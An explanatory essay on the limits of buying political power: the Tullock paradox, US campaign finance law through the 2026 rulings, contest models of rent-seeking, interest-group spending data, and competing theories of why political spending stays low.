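# Limits on buying political power: the Tullock paradox, weak campaign effects and failed self-funded campaigns

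## How can private money enter politics, and what is it meant to buy?

Private money from people, companies and unions funds much of democratic politics, including election campaigns, advertisements about proposed laws, and lobbyists who press officials for favourable decisions. Most voters believe that this money influences policy. Weschle's research review, *Campaign Finance*, cites a 2015 New York Times survey in which 85% of respondents said that legislators at least sometimes promote policies that directly help their donors. Politicians seem to agree. In a 2002 survey of US state legislators, only 13% said that contributions had no effect on the content or passage of bills.

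Many older studies by political scientists found that money had little or no effect on elections or laws, although Weschle argues that newer studies, with better data and methods, find larger effects. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics when government decisions are worth so much to the people and companies they affect. This gap between what is spent to influence government and what its decisions are worth is called the Tullock paradox. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the gap had not closed. Either influence is very cheap, or money buys less of it than most people think. Which of these is true will matter more if AI creates fortunes many times larger than the total cost of a country's elections.

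### The routes

The most familiar route is the contribution, money that a donor gives to a candidate, party or political committee, which then decides how to spend it. Weschle sorts donors' motives using a scheme from the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman. A donor with an influence motive expects access to the politician in return, such as a meeting to argue a case. A donor with an electoral motive just wants a preferred candidate to win. Most gifts are too small to affect who wins, but many people give anyway because they enjoy showing their support.

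In a survey of individual US donors that Weschle cites, 98% said that agreeing with the candidate's ideology was an important reason for giving, and 90% said the same of affecting the election result. Few donors would admit in a survey to buying influence, so these answers probably make their motives look slightly better than they are. Companies and interest groups behave more like investors. When a legislator joins an important committee, donations from the industries it oversees rise, and they fall again when the legislator leaves. Ideological supporters would have no reason to give this way.

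A person or group can also make an independent expenditure, which is spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The money goes to television stations, advertising firms and canvassers rather than to the candidate. The spender hopes to change who holds office, and perhaps to earn the winner's gratitude. Because the spending is not coordinated, the candidate cannot correct a bad advertisement or change when it runs.

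A self-funded candidate pays for most of the campaign from personal wealth. The money is meant to buy the office itself. Because the payer and the recipient are the same person, the candidate does not have to trust a politician to return a favour. This makes self-funding a useful test of what money can do, since fewer things can go wrong between spending the money and getting what it was meant to buy.

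In many US states and cities, voters decide some laws directly through ballot measures. Donors who want to pass or block a measure can give to committees that campaign for or against it. In 1980, for example, Californians rejected a measure to restrict smoking in public places. Its supporters had collected about $676,000 and its opponents more than $2.75 million, with four tobacco companies giving between $300,000 and $1 million each. These figures come from Justice Byron White's dissent in a 1981 Supreme Court case, which FindLaw reproduces. White thought that large contributors could at least block measures, but admitted that nobody could prove that heavy spending had bought any particular result.

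Lobbying is aimed at officials already in office. A company, union or other group pays its own staff or a hired firm to make its case to legislators and regulators. The money goes to the lobbyist, who gives officials arguments, information and sometimes draft text for a bill. Often the client wants a rent, a gain from a favourable government decision rather than from producing something, such as a subsidy or a protected market. Weschle notes that changing one or two sentences while a bill is still in committee could bring large benefits to a company or industry, and that only insiders might notice. Recent studies also suggest that a contribution helps the donor's lobbyist get access to officials.

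Bribery is the illegal route. The payer gives an official something of value in return for an agreed act, such as awarding a contract or voting a certain way. A donor can legally give $3,500 to a senator because the senator supports oil drilling, but giving any amount in exchange for a promised vote is a bribe. Lawyers call such an exchange a quid pro quo. In *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, describes quid pro quo corruption as contributions in exchange for official action. A briber gets a more definite promise than a lawful donor does, but cannot go to court if the official takes the money and does nothing.

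### What US law allows

The Federal Election Campaign Act, as Congress amended it in 1974, capped contributions, candidates' total spending, candidates' use of their own money, and independent expenditures in federal elections. The Supreme Court struck down most of the spending caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) but kept the caps on contributions.

The Court reasoned, as the FEC recounts in *Buckley v. Valeo*, that reaching an audience costs money, so a limit on political spending also limits political speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Only a strong public interest could justify such a limit, and the Court accepted preventing corruption as one. A large gift to a candidate could be part of a corrupt bargain, which justified a cap on contributions (then $1,000 per election). Independent spending seemed less dangerous because the spender had not arranged it with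 the candidate. The Court thought that candidates' use of their own money lowered the risk of corruption because it made them less dependent on donors.

The Court also rejected the argument from the government's side that spending caps would make elections more equal. It said that candidates with more support would naturally have more to spend, and that a cap might hurt a challenger who needed to become better known. In *Buckley*, the Court did uphold the rules that make campaigns disclose their donors. Since that 1976 ruling, US law has limited what a person may give to a candidate but not what a person may spend.

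Two rulings in 2010 allowed more independent political spending by companies and groups. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, wanted to offer a film about Hillary Clinton through video-on-demand close to the 2008 primaries, when the law banned corporations from paying for such broadcasts. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and held that corporations may make independent expenditures. According to the FEC, the decision left in place the disclosure rules and the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures. It reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither do contributions that fund it. The FEC notes that this holding does not affect direct contributions to candidates.

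*SpeechNow* is the legal basis of the super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures. Cameron (2026), in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, reports a New York Times count that 20 people put more than $2 billion into federal races in the 2026 midterms. *SpeechNow* is a large part of the reason they could do so. Both courts assumed that the spending would be independent and that the public would know who paid. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, disputes both points in *Defending Federal Limits on Corporate Spending in Elections (Citizens United v. FEC)*. It argues that much of the money is "dark", meaning that its donors stay hidden, and that supposedly independent groups increasingly coordinate with candidates.

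The Supreme Court has treated ballot measures differently from candidate elections, since they elect no officeholder who could be corrupted. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it let corporations spend on ballot measures because, in the FEC's account, a popular vote does not carry the risk of corruption that a candidate election does. In 1981 the Court used similar reasoning to strike down a $250 cap on contributions to ballot-measure committees in Berkeley, California.

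The table shows how these rules apply to one wealthy American. The dollar limits come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), and the last two rows follow from *Buckley* and the Berkeley case.

| Where the money goes | Most that one person may give, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| A federal candidate | $3,500 per election |
| A PAC that gives to candidates | $5,000 per year |
| State and local committees of a party | $10,000 per year, combined |
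| A national party committee | $44,300 per year |
| Each special account of a national party (convention, legal costs, buildings) | $132,900 per year |
| A super PAC | No limit |
| The person's own campaign | No limit |
| A ballot-measure committee | No limit |

The contribution limit applies separately to primary and general elections, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 over a full cycle, as Inside Political Law explained in *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). There was also a cap on the total one person could give to all federal candidates and parties until the Supreme Court removed it in 2014, in one of several rulings against campaign finance limits that OPB listed in *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). In 2022 the Court struck down restrictions on candidates' loans to their own campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's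 *Supreme Court will consider walking back campaign spending limits even further* (2025). Such loans are attractive to rich candidates because later donors may pay them back.

In the most recent change, the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, ruling 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Spending counts as coordinated if, for instance, the party consults the campaign about the content or timing of an advertisement. The caps for 2026 had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.07 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state, and from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate.

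Congress's caps were meant to stop a donor who had reached the $3,500 limit from giving a much larger sum to the party, which could then spend it for the same candidate. The majority thought that other rules already deal with this. If a donor earmarks a gift to a party for a particular candidate, the gift counts towards the candidate limit, and parties and candidates must disclose what they receive and spend. Justice Elena Kagan disagreed, warning in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal that a donor could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, and that the candidate could ask for it. Much of the disagreement is about whether earmarking rules can catch an unwritten understanding.

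The ruling matters less to the very richest donors than to the parties, because these donors could already give unlimited amounts to super PACs, while gifts to parties are still limited. The National Law Review points to a footnote in which the Court confined its decision to parties, so outside groups still may not coordinate freely with candidates. This restriction limits the information super PACs get and means they pay more than candidates for the same television slot. Parties can now get the candidates' discounted rate by coordinating with them, according to ABC News' *What the Supreme Court's decision on campaign spending means for the midterms* (2026).

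### Rules in other democracies

Most democracies are stricter than the United States about spending. Weschle looked at the 2020 rules in the 118 countries that Freedom House rated free or partly free. About 65% of them limit what a candidate may spend, and around 45% limit what a party may spend. A clear majority also limit how much a donor may give. But about 60% set no limit on how much candidates may give their own campaigns, and a similar share let companies and unions contribute.

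The effect of allowing unlimited self-financing depends on whether spending is capped. In a country that caps spending but not self-financing, a billionaire can pay for an entire campaign but can't legally outspend a rival who raises enough to reach the cap. In the United States, which caps neither, the billionaire can also outspend every rival.

Parties must file regular financial reports in 92% of the countries, but only about 15% of the countries, including Germany, Brazil and the United Kingdom, have comprehensive disclosure rules and enforce them. The United States is among the roughly one third that enforce disclosure rules with gaps.

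The sources of money also differ between countries. Many ordinary Americans give small sums to campaigns, which is rare elsewhere. Campaigns in other countries rely more on public subsidies, and in Western Europe on party members' dues. Companies and candidates are important sources in many places. Researchers know much less about campaign finance outside the United States. More than two-thirds of the articles on the subject in seven leading political science journals from 2013 to 2022 studied the US. Most of the evidence on what money can buy therefore comes from a country that, unlike most, puts no general cap on candidates' spending.

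### From money to policy

Suppose a company wants a tariff and hopes to get it by helping a friendly candidate into the Senate. Money from the company or its executives has to fund campaign activity, such as advertisements and canvassing. That activity has to win enough votes to elect the candidate, who then has to deliver the policy. Other routes skip some of these steps. A ballot-measure donor needs votes but no officeholder, since the vote itself makes the law. Lobbyists and bribers don't need to win votes, because they approach someone who already has power. A self-funded candidate who only wants to be a senator just needs to win the election.

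A limit can arise at each link. Legal caps, and the higher prices that outside groups pay for airtime, restrict how much campaign activity money can buy. That activity may not win votes, because people may ignore the advertisements, the other side may answer them, or voters may turn against a candidate when they see who is paying. Extra votes only matter if they carry the candidate past a rival, so even a very effective campaign doesn't change the result in a seat that was already safe or lost. The winner may also fail to deliver what the donor wanted. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that any one contribution is a tiny share of what a national politician raises and may not sway that politician, and that a politician it does sway can still lose the fight over the bill.

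## Why is so little spent on politics compared with what governments control?

If spending money reliably worked at each of these steps, companies and donors should spend far more on politics than they do. Tullock made this point in 1972 in "The Purchase of Politicians", a two-page note in the *Western Economic Journal*. US campaigns spent about $200 million at the time. As Ansolabehere and colleagues explain, donors who wanted a normal return on that sum would expect $250–300 million back at most, but the public spending and regulation they might hope to influence was worth hundreds of billions. If they were buying government decisions, they were paying less than a cent for each dollar of value.

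This was awkward for Tullock, because his own earlier work implied that people would spend heavily to win favours from government. Economists in the 1950s had estimated that monopolies cost society very little, such as 0.07% of national output in one US study. In 1967 Tullock argued that they had left out the money companies spend on becoming monopolies. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that would earn an extra $100 if its competitors disappeared. It would gain by spending up to $99 to get rid of them, for example by persuading the government to keep them out. In 1974 the economist Anne Krueger published much the same theory and called the activity rent-seeking, the name that stuck.

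According to Hillman and Ursprung's *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (2016), early estimates of the cost of rent-seeking assumed that rivals for a rent would together spend as much as it was worth. Spending in US politics was far lower. Tullock returned to the problem in 1989 and 1993, in effect asking whether his own theory mattered much in practice. He suggested that spending was low because voters punish open handouts and members of an interest group rely on each other to pay.

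### How much should rivals spend?

Tullock stated the puzzle in 1972, eight years before "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980), the paper to which writers often trace it. The 1980 paper added a contest model, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and each one's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with the others. The prize could be a subsidy, a contract or public office. For the last of these, Corchón's *The theory of contests* uses two parties competing through advertising as an opening example.

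Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and rival i spends xᵢ. Its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the result. If r is 0, everyone has the same chance no matter how much they spend. If r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. If r is 2, a company that spends twice as much as its only rival wins four times out of five.

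Losers don't get their money back, so rival i expects to gain pᵢV − xᵢ. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to pᵢV. Write T for the sum of the other rivals' xʳ, so that pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (xᵢʳ + T). The condition is then

r xᵢʳ⁻¹ T V / (xᵢʳ + T)² = 1

If the rivals are all alike, they all spend the same amount x. T is then (n−1)xʳ, most of the powers of x cancel, and the result is

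x = r(n−1)V / n²

Together the n rivals spend r(n−1)V/n. If two companies compete for a subsidy worth $100 million and r equals 1, each spends $25 million, so together they spend half the subsidy's value. Neither company can do better by changing only its own spending. If one raised its spending to $36 million, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 59%, but its expected gain would fall from $25 million to about $23 million. With ten companies, each spends $9 million, and together they spend 90% of the subsidy's value.

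The formula holds only if no rival would do better by spending nothing. Each rival's expected gain is V(n − r(n−1))/n², which is negative when r is greater than n/(n−1). Equal spending is therefore an equilibrium only up to that limit, which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.1 for ten.

Economists also use the name "Tullock's paradox" for what happens above this limit, which probably helps explain the confusion over dates. With two rivals and r above 2, the formula implies that their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize. Both would lose money on average, so both should stay out. But if both stay out, either one could win the prize with a single dollar, so staying out isn't an equilibrium. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that there is an equilibrium in which the rivals vary their spending at random, and that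 their combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average.

Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi (2005), in *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures*, offered a different solution, in which each rival sometimes stays out and occasionally nobody claims the prize. In Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox*, Parisi used this to explain why companies spend so little on politics, which treats the 1972 and 1980 problems as one. The explanation fits poorly. If r is 4, the two rivals still spend eight ninths of the prize on average. Spending gets very low only if r is enormous, and then the rivals hardly ever enter, whereas in real life somebody does collect the subsidies and contracts. The solution itself also has a gap, because a company that entered with one dollar would win the whole prize whenever its rival stayed out, which is better than the zero profit it expects from the proposed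 strategy.

People in laboratories often spend more than the contest model predicts. Hillman and Ursprung note that in some experiments the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth. Baye and colleagues discuss a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt in which the overspending was milder. Players competed for an $8 prize. With r equal to 1, the model predicts that they will spend 50% of the prize between them, and they spent 56%. With r equal to 3, they spent 84%, which is within the model's limit of 100%.

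### What interest groups spent

Real interest groups spend far less than half of what is at stake. The table gives figures that Ansolabehere and colleagues collected, along with the benefit per dollar calculated from them.

| Interest | Contributions | What the government provided | Benefit per dollar contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar producers | $192,000 (1985) | More than $5 billion over five years | More than $26,000 |
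| Defence firms | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion of contracts (2000) | About $10,000 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion of loans and price supports (2000) | About $6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million (2000) | Almost $1 billion of price supports (2002 farm act) | About $750 |
| Oil and gas firms | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion of energy subsidies (1999) | About $50 |

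The best return in the table is about 500 times the worst. If contributions were ordinary investments, returns would be roughly similar across industries, since donors would move their money to wherever it earned most. The returns in the table would also attract more money until they fell to normal levels.

The sugar example is the most striking but also the least reliable, because it depends on the economist Thomas Stratmann's estimate that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry made a vote for its subsidy almost certain. The House kept the subsidy in 1985 by 267 votes to 146, and he estimated that without the contributions it would have lost by 203 to 210. The $192,000 is the price of those 64 extra votes at $3,000 each. The benefit comes from a government estimate that the programme moved $1.1 billion a year from consumers to producers between 1989 and 1991. If Stratmann overestimated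 the effect of $3,000, the sugar industry's return was smaller than these figures suggest.

The contributions in the other rows include personal gifts by employees, who may not have been thinking about their employer. Most of the $134 billion in contracts also paid for wages and equipment rather than profit. If only 5% of it, or $6.7 billion, was rent, two equal rivals competing for that rent with r equal to 1 would together spend about $3.4 billion. That is still around 250 times what the defence firms contributed.

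The table also leaves out lobbying, which was the larger expense. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on federal lobbying in 1997–1998, ten times what their PACs gave. If defence firms had the same ratio, they spent about $145 million on lobbying and contributions combined, less than a twentieth of the prediction. Two rivals would choose to spend so little on such a prize only if r were about 0.04. At that value, a company that doubled its spending would raise its chance of winning from 50% to just under 51%. So if the contest model is right and the companies were sensible, spending more would barely have improved their chances.

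There's a similar gap for the government as a whole. Candidates, parties and groups raised and spent $3 billion in the 2000 elections, when the federal government spent $2 trillion a year. Most of that $2 trillion didn't depend on who won, because no winner was going to abolish pensions. But if winning gave a party control over just 1% of federal spending for four years, the prize would be worth $80 billion, and with r equal to 1 two parties and their backers would spend a total of $40 billion to win it.

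### Did the law hold spending down?

Contribution limits are unlikely to explain the low spending, because few donors in 2000 were anywhere near them. A PAC could give a candidate $10,000 over a two-year cycle, but the average PAC contribution was $1,700, and only 4% of contributions were at or near the limit. PACs would have given six times as much if they had given the maximum to every candidate they already supported. If every active company, union and trade PAC had given the maximum to every member of Congress running again, the total would have been about $10 billion, or 40 times what they gave.

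About 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had no PAC, and in roughly a third of industries no firm had one. A PAC's contributions had to come from managers and other individuals, not from the company's own money. This may have kept some totals low, but the managers weren't giving much either. Ansolabehere and colleagues looked at 94 top executives at 12 very large companies and found that they gave an average of $7,500 each over two years, about 0.05% of their pay, when the law allowed $25,000 a year. Companies and unions could also give the parties unlimited "soft money" until Congress restricted it in 2002. They gave about $380 million from their own treasuries in the 2000 cycle, mostly in this form.

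Money in politics also did not grow as government did. Presidential campaign spending was about three times as large a share of the economy in the 1880s and 1890s as it has typically been since. That share fell sharply in the first decade of the twentieth century, after reforms such as the secret ballot made it hard to buy votes, and then stayed about the same from 1912 to 2000. Over that period the federal government took on pensions, health care and most of modern regulation. If donors had been bidding for what government controls, their spending should have risen as government grew.

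### Has the gap closed since 2000?

Spending on congressional elections rose from $5.7 billion in 2018 to between $8.9 billion and $9.5 billion in each of the 2020, 2022 and 2024 cycles. In January 2026, Neugarten (2026), in *political ad spending is projected to reach a new high*, reported a forecast by the tracking firm AdImpact that advertisers would spend $10.8 billion on political advertising in the 2026 cycle, over 20% more than in 2022. AdImpact's final count was above $12 billion, according to Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, making these the first midterms to draw more advertising than a presidential cycle.

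Advertising is only part of the cost of an election. The Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026) puts the total cost of federal and state races in 2022 at more than $16.7 billion, citing the research group OpenSecrets. If total costs rose in line with advertising, the 2026 elections cost about $22 billion.

Political spending also includes lobbying, which came to $3.5 billion in 2018 according to OpenSecrets, more than double the yearly rate of the late 1990s. Slate Star Codex's *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* adds this to about $5 billion spent on the 2018 elections and about $500 million a year for think tanks, and compares the total with the US almond industry's earnings, which are higher at $12 billion a year.

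A generous estimate of political spending in the 2026 cycle is $35 billion over two years, with $25 billion for elections and $5 billion a year for lobbying. The federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year, so this is only about 0.25% of federal spending over the same period. It is about 0.06% of GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. A similar estimate for 2000, with $3 billion for elections and $3 billion for lobbying, gives 0.15% of two years' federal spending. Much of the apparent increase comes from counting more races, because the 2026 figure includes state elections and the 2000 figure doesn't.

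Slate Star Codex also applies the puzzle to single companies. Exxon had revenue of about $280 billion a year and, by its own records, spent about $1 million per election cycle on politics. The essay suggests that Exxon should be willing to spend 4% of its revenue to stop regulations that would cost it 5%. The 4% figure is too high, because it comes to about $11 billion, and one reader replied that Exxon's yearly profit had recently been closer to $20 billion. No board would approve spending half the company's profit on politics without a very certain return. But even 1% of that profit would be $200 million, 200 times what Exxon reported.

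The essay makes the same argument about the prices of media companies. The Washington Post sold for $250 million in 2013, and Tumblr, a social network with tens of millions of users who often discuss politics, sold for about $3 million. If control over what people read about politics were worth billions, somebody should have offered more. But according to the essay, the prices might be low because a new owner who changed a newspaper's politics would lose many of its staff and readers.

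### Do the biggest donors of 2026 change the picture?

The source of the money has changed more than its size relative to government. In the 2000 cycle about 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each, and PACs put only $20 million into independent expenditures. In the 2026 cycle outside groups spent more than the candidates did. They reported $4.0 billion of independent spending on House and Senate races up to November 13, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026). The candidates had spent about $3.2 billion in the filings available on October 28, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026), though that figure will rise a little as later reports come in. By the spring, outside groups had already paid for more than 60% of the advertising in federal races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date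 is via streaming* (2026).

Very few people supplied this outside money. Cameron reports an OpenSecrets finding that 1% of donors gave 98% of the donations to outside groups, and that 100 individuals accounted for 64% of the spending. The top 50 donors gave almost $2.8 billion, most of it from the 20 people who put more than $2 billion into federal races. Elon Musk gave the most, about $445 million, followed by Richard Uihlein, who owns a packaging and industrial supplies company, with $142 million, and the investor Jeff Yass with $109 million.

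This weakens the version of the puzzle in which rich people and companies hardly bother with campaign finance and ordinary donors pay for most of it. That was a reasonable description in 2003, but a few rich people now spend heavily. Musk alone spent more than 30 times what the whole defence industry contributed in 2000, not adjusted for inflation.

Even these sums are small compared with what government controls. The $2 billion from the top 20 donors is about 0.03% of one year's federal spending. That figure leaves out hidden donations and those made after October 14, when the last pre-election reports end, but even three times as much would be less than 0.1%. Super PACs make the low total harder to explain, because donors who want to spend more no longer face a legal limit.

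The biggest donors are not short of money either. Cameron describes Musk as a near-trillionaire, so $445 million was around 0.05% of his fortune. Less than 4% of it would have covered the $35 billion spent on all campaigns and lobbyists on both sides.

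## Is political influence cheap, or does money buy little of it?

There are two broad explanations for why donors who could afford to spend more on politics don't. Influence may be cheap, so donors get what they want for small sums. Or money may buy so little influence that few people think it worth spending.

Low political spending is consistent with both answers, but it is reassuring only if money buys little influence. Suppose someone worth $500 billion wants Congress to repeal a law. If influence is cheap, a few million dollars might be enough, and only a rival buyer or an alarmed public could stop the repeal. If money buys little influence, the same person could spend $10 billion and still fail.

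Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* collects a 2013 exchange in which four writers broadly agreed that political spending is low but disagreed about why. Fred Smith, founder of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opened it with *Public Choice and Political Advocacy*. Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist Raymond La Raja and the legal scholar Francesco Parisi replied.

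### Competing sellers and promises nobody can enforce

Ansolabehere described two extreme cases and thought neither was true of the United States. In the first, influence costs almost nothing because many politicians compete to sell favours to one company, and each worries that it might go to a colleague instead. In the second, every company needs the same politician, who can demand large sums just for leaving them alone. Every large company would give if tiny gifts reliably brought huge returns, and would have to give if politicians could extort money, but many give nothing.

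Ansolabehere preferred to think of a market with many buyers and many sellers, in which political spending earns about as much as any other investment. Prices do seem to rise with a politician's power. He reported that to a company with business before a congressional committee, a member of that committee is worth about three times as much as a typical member. His theory predicts normal returns only as an average over everyone who tried, and figures like sugar's $26,000 per dollar come from an industry that won. Smith made a similar complaint about the research, much of which he thought was little more than anecdotes about a company that spent one sum and obtained another. Such anecdotes don't show how many others spent money and got nothing. If a study counted the failures too and still found enormous returns, it would cast serious doubt on Ansolabehere's theory.

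A single enormously rich donor would also push politics towards his first extreme case, with one dominant buyer and many sellers.

Smith's own explanation was that nobody can enforce a political deal. Politicians may break their promises or negotiate with the other side at the same time, and a war or a scandal can wipe out years of lobbying. He quoted a remark that you can rent politicians but not buy them. Buyers will pay less for a promise that may be broken, but this doesn't make favours cheaper, because they have to buy more promises to get each one. If politicians keep one promise in ten, the promise of a $100 million favour is worth $10 million, and it takes ten such promises on average to get one favour. Broken promises could explain a return of $10,000 per dollar among the winners only if almost every deal failed.

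McCarty and Rothenberg (1996), in *Commitment and the campaign contribution contract*, tested whether politicians enforce long-term deals with donors. If they did, a PAC that had treated the winner of an election badly should have to give more at the next one to regain favour. They examined about 115,000 decisions by large corporate, labour and trade PACs on whether and how much to give to long-serving members of Congress between 1977 and 1986. Legislators hardly punished such PACs, which supports Smith's view that deals are hard to enforce, at least for politicians.

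### Threats that cost nothing

Donors may be better able to punish politicians than the reverse. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) modeled voters who judge candidates partly on their policies and partly on impressions created by campaign spending. In the model, a candidate loses as much from a dollar given to her opponent as she gains from a dollar given to her. An interest group can therefore get its way by threatening to fund the opponent, and it spends nothing if the threat works.

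In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates for supporting its policy, and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to him, so she offers as much support as a $12,000 gift would ordinarily buy. The weaker candidate gets nothing, but if he refuses to support the policy, his rival gets $10,000 instead of $2,000, so he offers $8,000 worth of support. The group has bought $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

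Chamon and Kaplan studied the sugar industry, counting its threats to fund politicians' opponents as well as its actual contributions. The industry gained about $1 billion from its federal programme in 1998 and contributed $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Of its 17 PACs, 11 had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could give one candidate. Together they could threaten every House winner with giving $110,000 to an opponent. Across 435 seats, that is $48 million, 40 times what they actually gave in House races. By Chamon and Kaplan's estimate, including the threats reduces the industry's return from about 1,000 to one to about ten to one.

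But the calculation counts the same money many times over. The PACs had about $800,000 in reserve between them, enough to carry out the full threat in seven races, so the industry couldn't have punished eight members who defied it together. A very rich buyer could carry out such a threat in every House race at once. At $10 million per race, that would cost $4.35 billion, or about half a percent of a near-trillionaire's fortune. On this theory, a huge fortune gives its owner influence even if they spend almost none of it.

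The main evidence for the theory is that interest groups rarely give to both sides of a race. In the model, a group that gave $2,000 to one candidate and $1,000 to her opponent could get the same support by giving $1,000 to the first and nothing to the second. Older models predict that groups without a strong party preference will split their money evenly in very close races. Chamon and Kaplan examined PACs that gave at least a quarter of their money to each party in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Even in races where the winner got 51% or less of the two-party vote, only 7.4% of these PACs' money was in matching gifts to both candidates, compared with the 100% expected from an even split.

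This fits the theory, but so does a simpler explanation: PACs back whoever they expect to win and don't risk annoying them by funding their opponents. Cases of retaliation would be better evidence. Tobacco PACs cut the Democrats' share of their contributions from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against the industry, and nearly quadrupled their total giving. Companies that just wanted friendlier legislators might have done the same. But Chamon and Kaplan note that the two main tobacco PACs they examined kept giving mostly to candidates who won easily, which is a poor way to change who gets elected.

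The model also implies that removing spending caps in 2010 should have made interest groups more influential, while the largest groups might have spent less because the threat of larger spending would influence legislators by itself. Outside spending has since grown enormously. The model allows for this, since smaller groups may spend more, but the biggest donors of 2026 evidently did not think that threats alone were enough. A clearer test would be whether legislators change their positions when a rich donor announces a fund to defeat opponents of some policy, before the fund has spent anything.

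### Paying only for decisive votes

A buyer can also get a result almost for free by making payments depend on how everyone votes. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green area from three neighbours at a very low price and build houses on it. The neighbours decide by majority vote, and all three oppose the sale because each would lose $10,000 if it went through.

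The developer promises each neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive, meaning that changing it would change the result. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

| How the other two vote | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no (the sale fails anyway) | $0 | Gains 1 cent |
| One yes, one no (this vote decides) | $0 | Loses $10,000, receives $10,000 and 1 cent |
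| Both yes (the sale passes anyway) | Loses $10,000 | Loses $10,000, receives 1 cent |

Voting yes is better by one cent in every row, so each neighbour votes yes whatever the others do, and the sale passes 3–0. No single vote is decisive, because the sale would still pass 2–1 without it. The developer therefore owes three cents in total. The neighbours lose $30,000 between them, possibly for a project that earns the developer only $1,000. A single owner would have demanded at least $10,000 to sell.

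The scheme works for a committee of any size under any voting rule except unanimity. Discussing the vote beforehand doesn't help the neighbours, because each would still gain a cent by breaking an agreement to vote no. Dal Bó offers the result as one explanation of the Tullock paradox, then relaxes its assumptions.

The neighbours must believe that the developer could and would pay what she promised. If two of them voted yes and one voted no, both yes votes would be decisive and she would owe $20,000. Dal Bó suggests that a large corporation dealing with one legislature after another might keep its promises to protect its reputation. Wealth also makes the promises more credible. If 218 of the 435 House members voted yes, all 218 would be decisive, and a buyer who had promised each of them $1 million would owe $218 million. The sugar PACs couldn't have made that promise believable, but a billionaire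 could, while expecting never to have to pay it.

The buyer also has to see how each person voted. With a secret ballot, the developer can only pay according to the result, so she has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, at a cost of about $20,000. The cost is the same if votes are public but she can only offer a fixed amount for a yes vote.

Legislators usually vote in public, which makes the trick possible but also lets voters hold them responsible. Suppose the three committee members are legislators, and each would lose a further $5,000 worth of electoral support if seen voting yes. The buyer must now pay all three $5,000, whether or not their votes are decisive, so the price rises from three cents to $15,000. Legislators who expect to lose their seats over a vote would charge much more. Members can also protect themselves by agreeing in advance to penalise anyone who votes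 yes, if they can enforce the agreement. Dal Bó thinks disciplined parties partly do this.

Finally, there must be no rival buyer. If somebody else offered each neighbour $1 to vote no, the developer would have to bid more than a few cents. Dal Bó shows that almost-free influence can survive if entering the bidding costs even a little, presumably because a rival who expects to lose won't bid. There may be no rival when the losers are scattered. The sugar programme cost American consumers about $2 billion in 1998, by the estimate Chamon and Kaplan cite, or only about $7 per person.

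If the theory is right, bought measures should pass with at least one vote to spare, because a bare majority would make every yes vote decisive. The House's 267–146 vote for sugar in 1985 fits this prediction, but any popular bill would also pass with votes to spare. Records from bribery cases would be more informative, because offers that depended on the final count would support the theory and flat payments for each vote would count against it.

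### Giving as consumption

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors give as a form of consumption, much as they might give to public radio, rather than to buy influence. People give because they care about the cause, find an election exciting or have a friend who asks them to. If so, total giving should rise with people's incomes rather than with government spending.

National figures can't separate these explanations, because average income and federal spending grew almost in step. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore compared elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000. When a state's income per person rose by 1%, campaign spending per person rose by about 1.2%. They found no separate effect of state government spending after allowing for income, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Campaign spending was also much higher in close races, which could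 be because donors find them more exciting or because they think their money matters more there.

A study of 15 large corporations found that in 1998 they gave $1.6 billion to charities, about 100 times the $16 million they gave to political campaigns.

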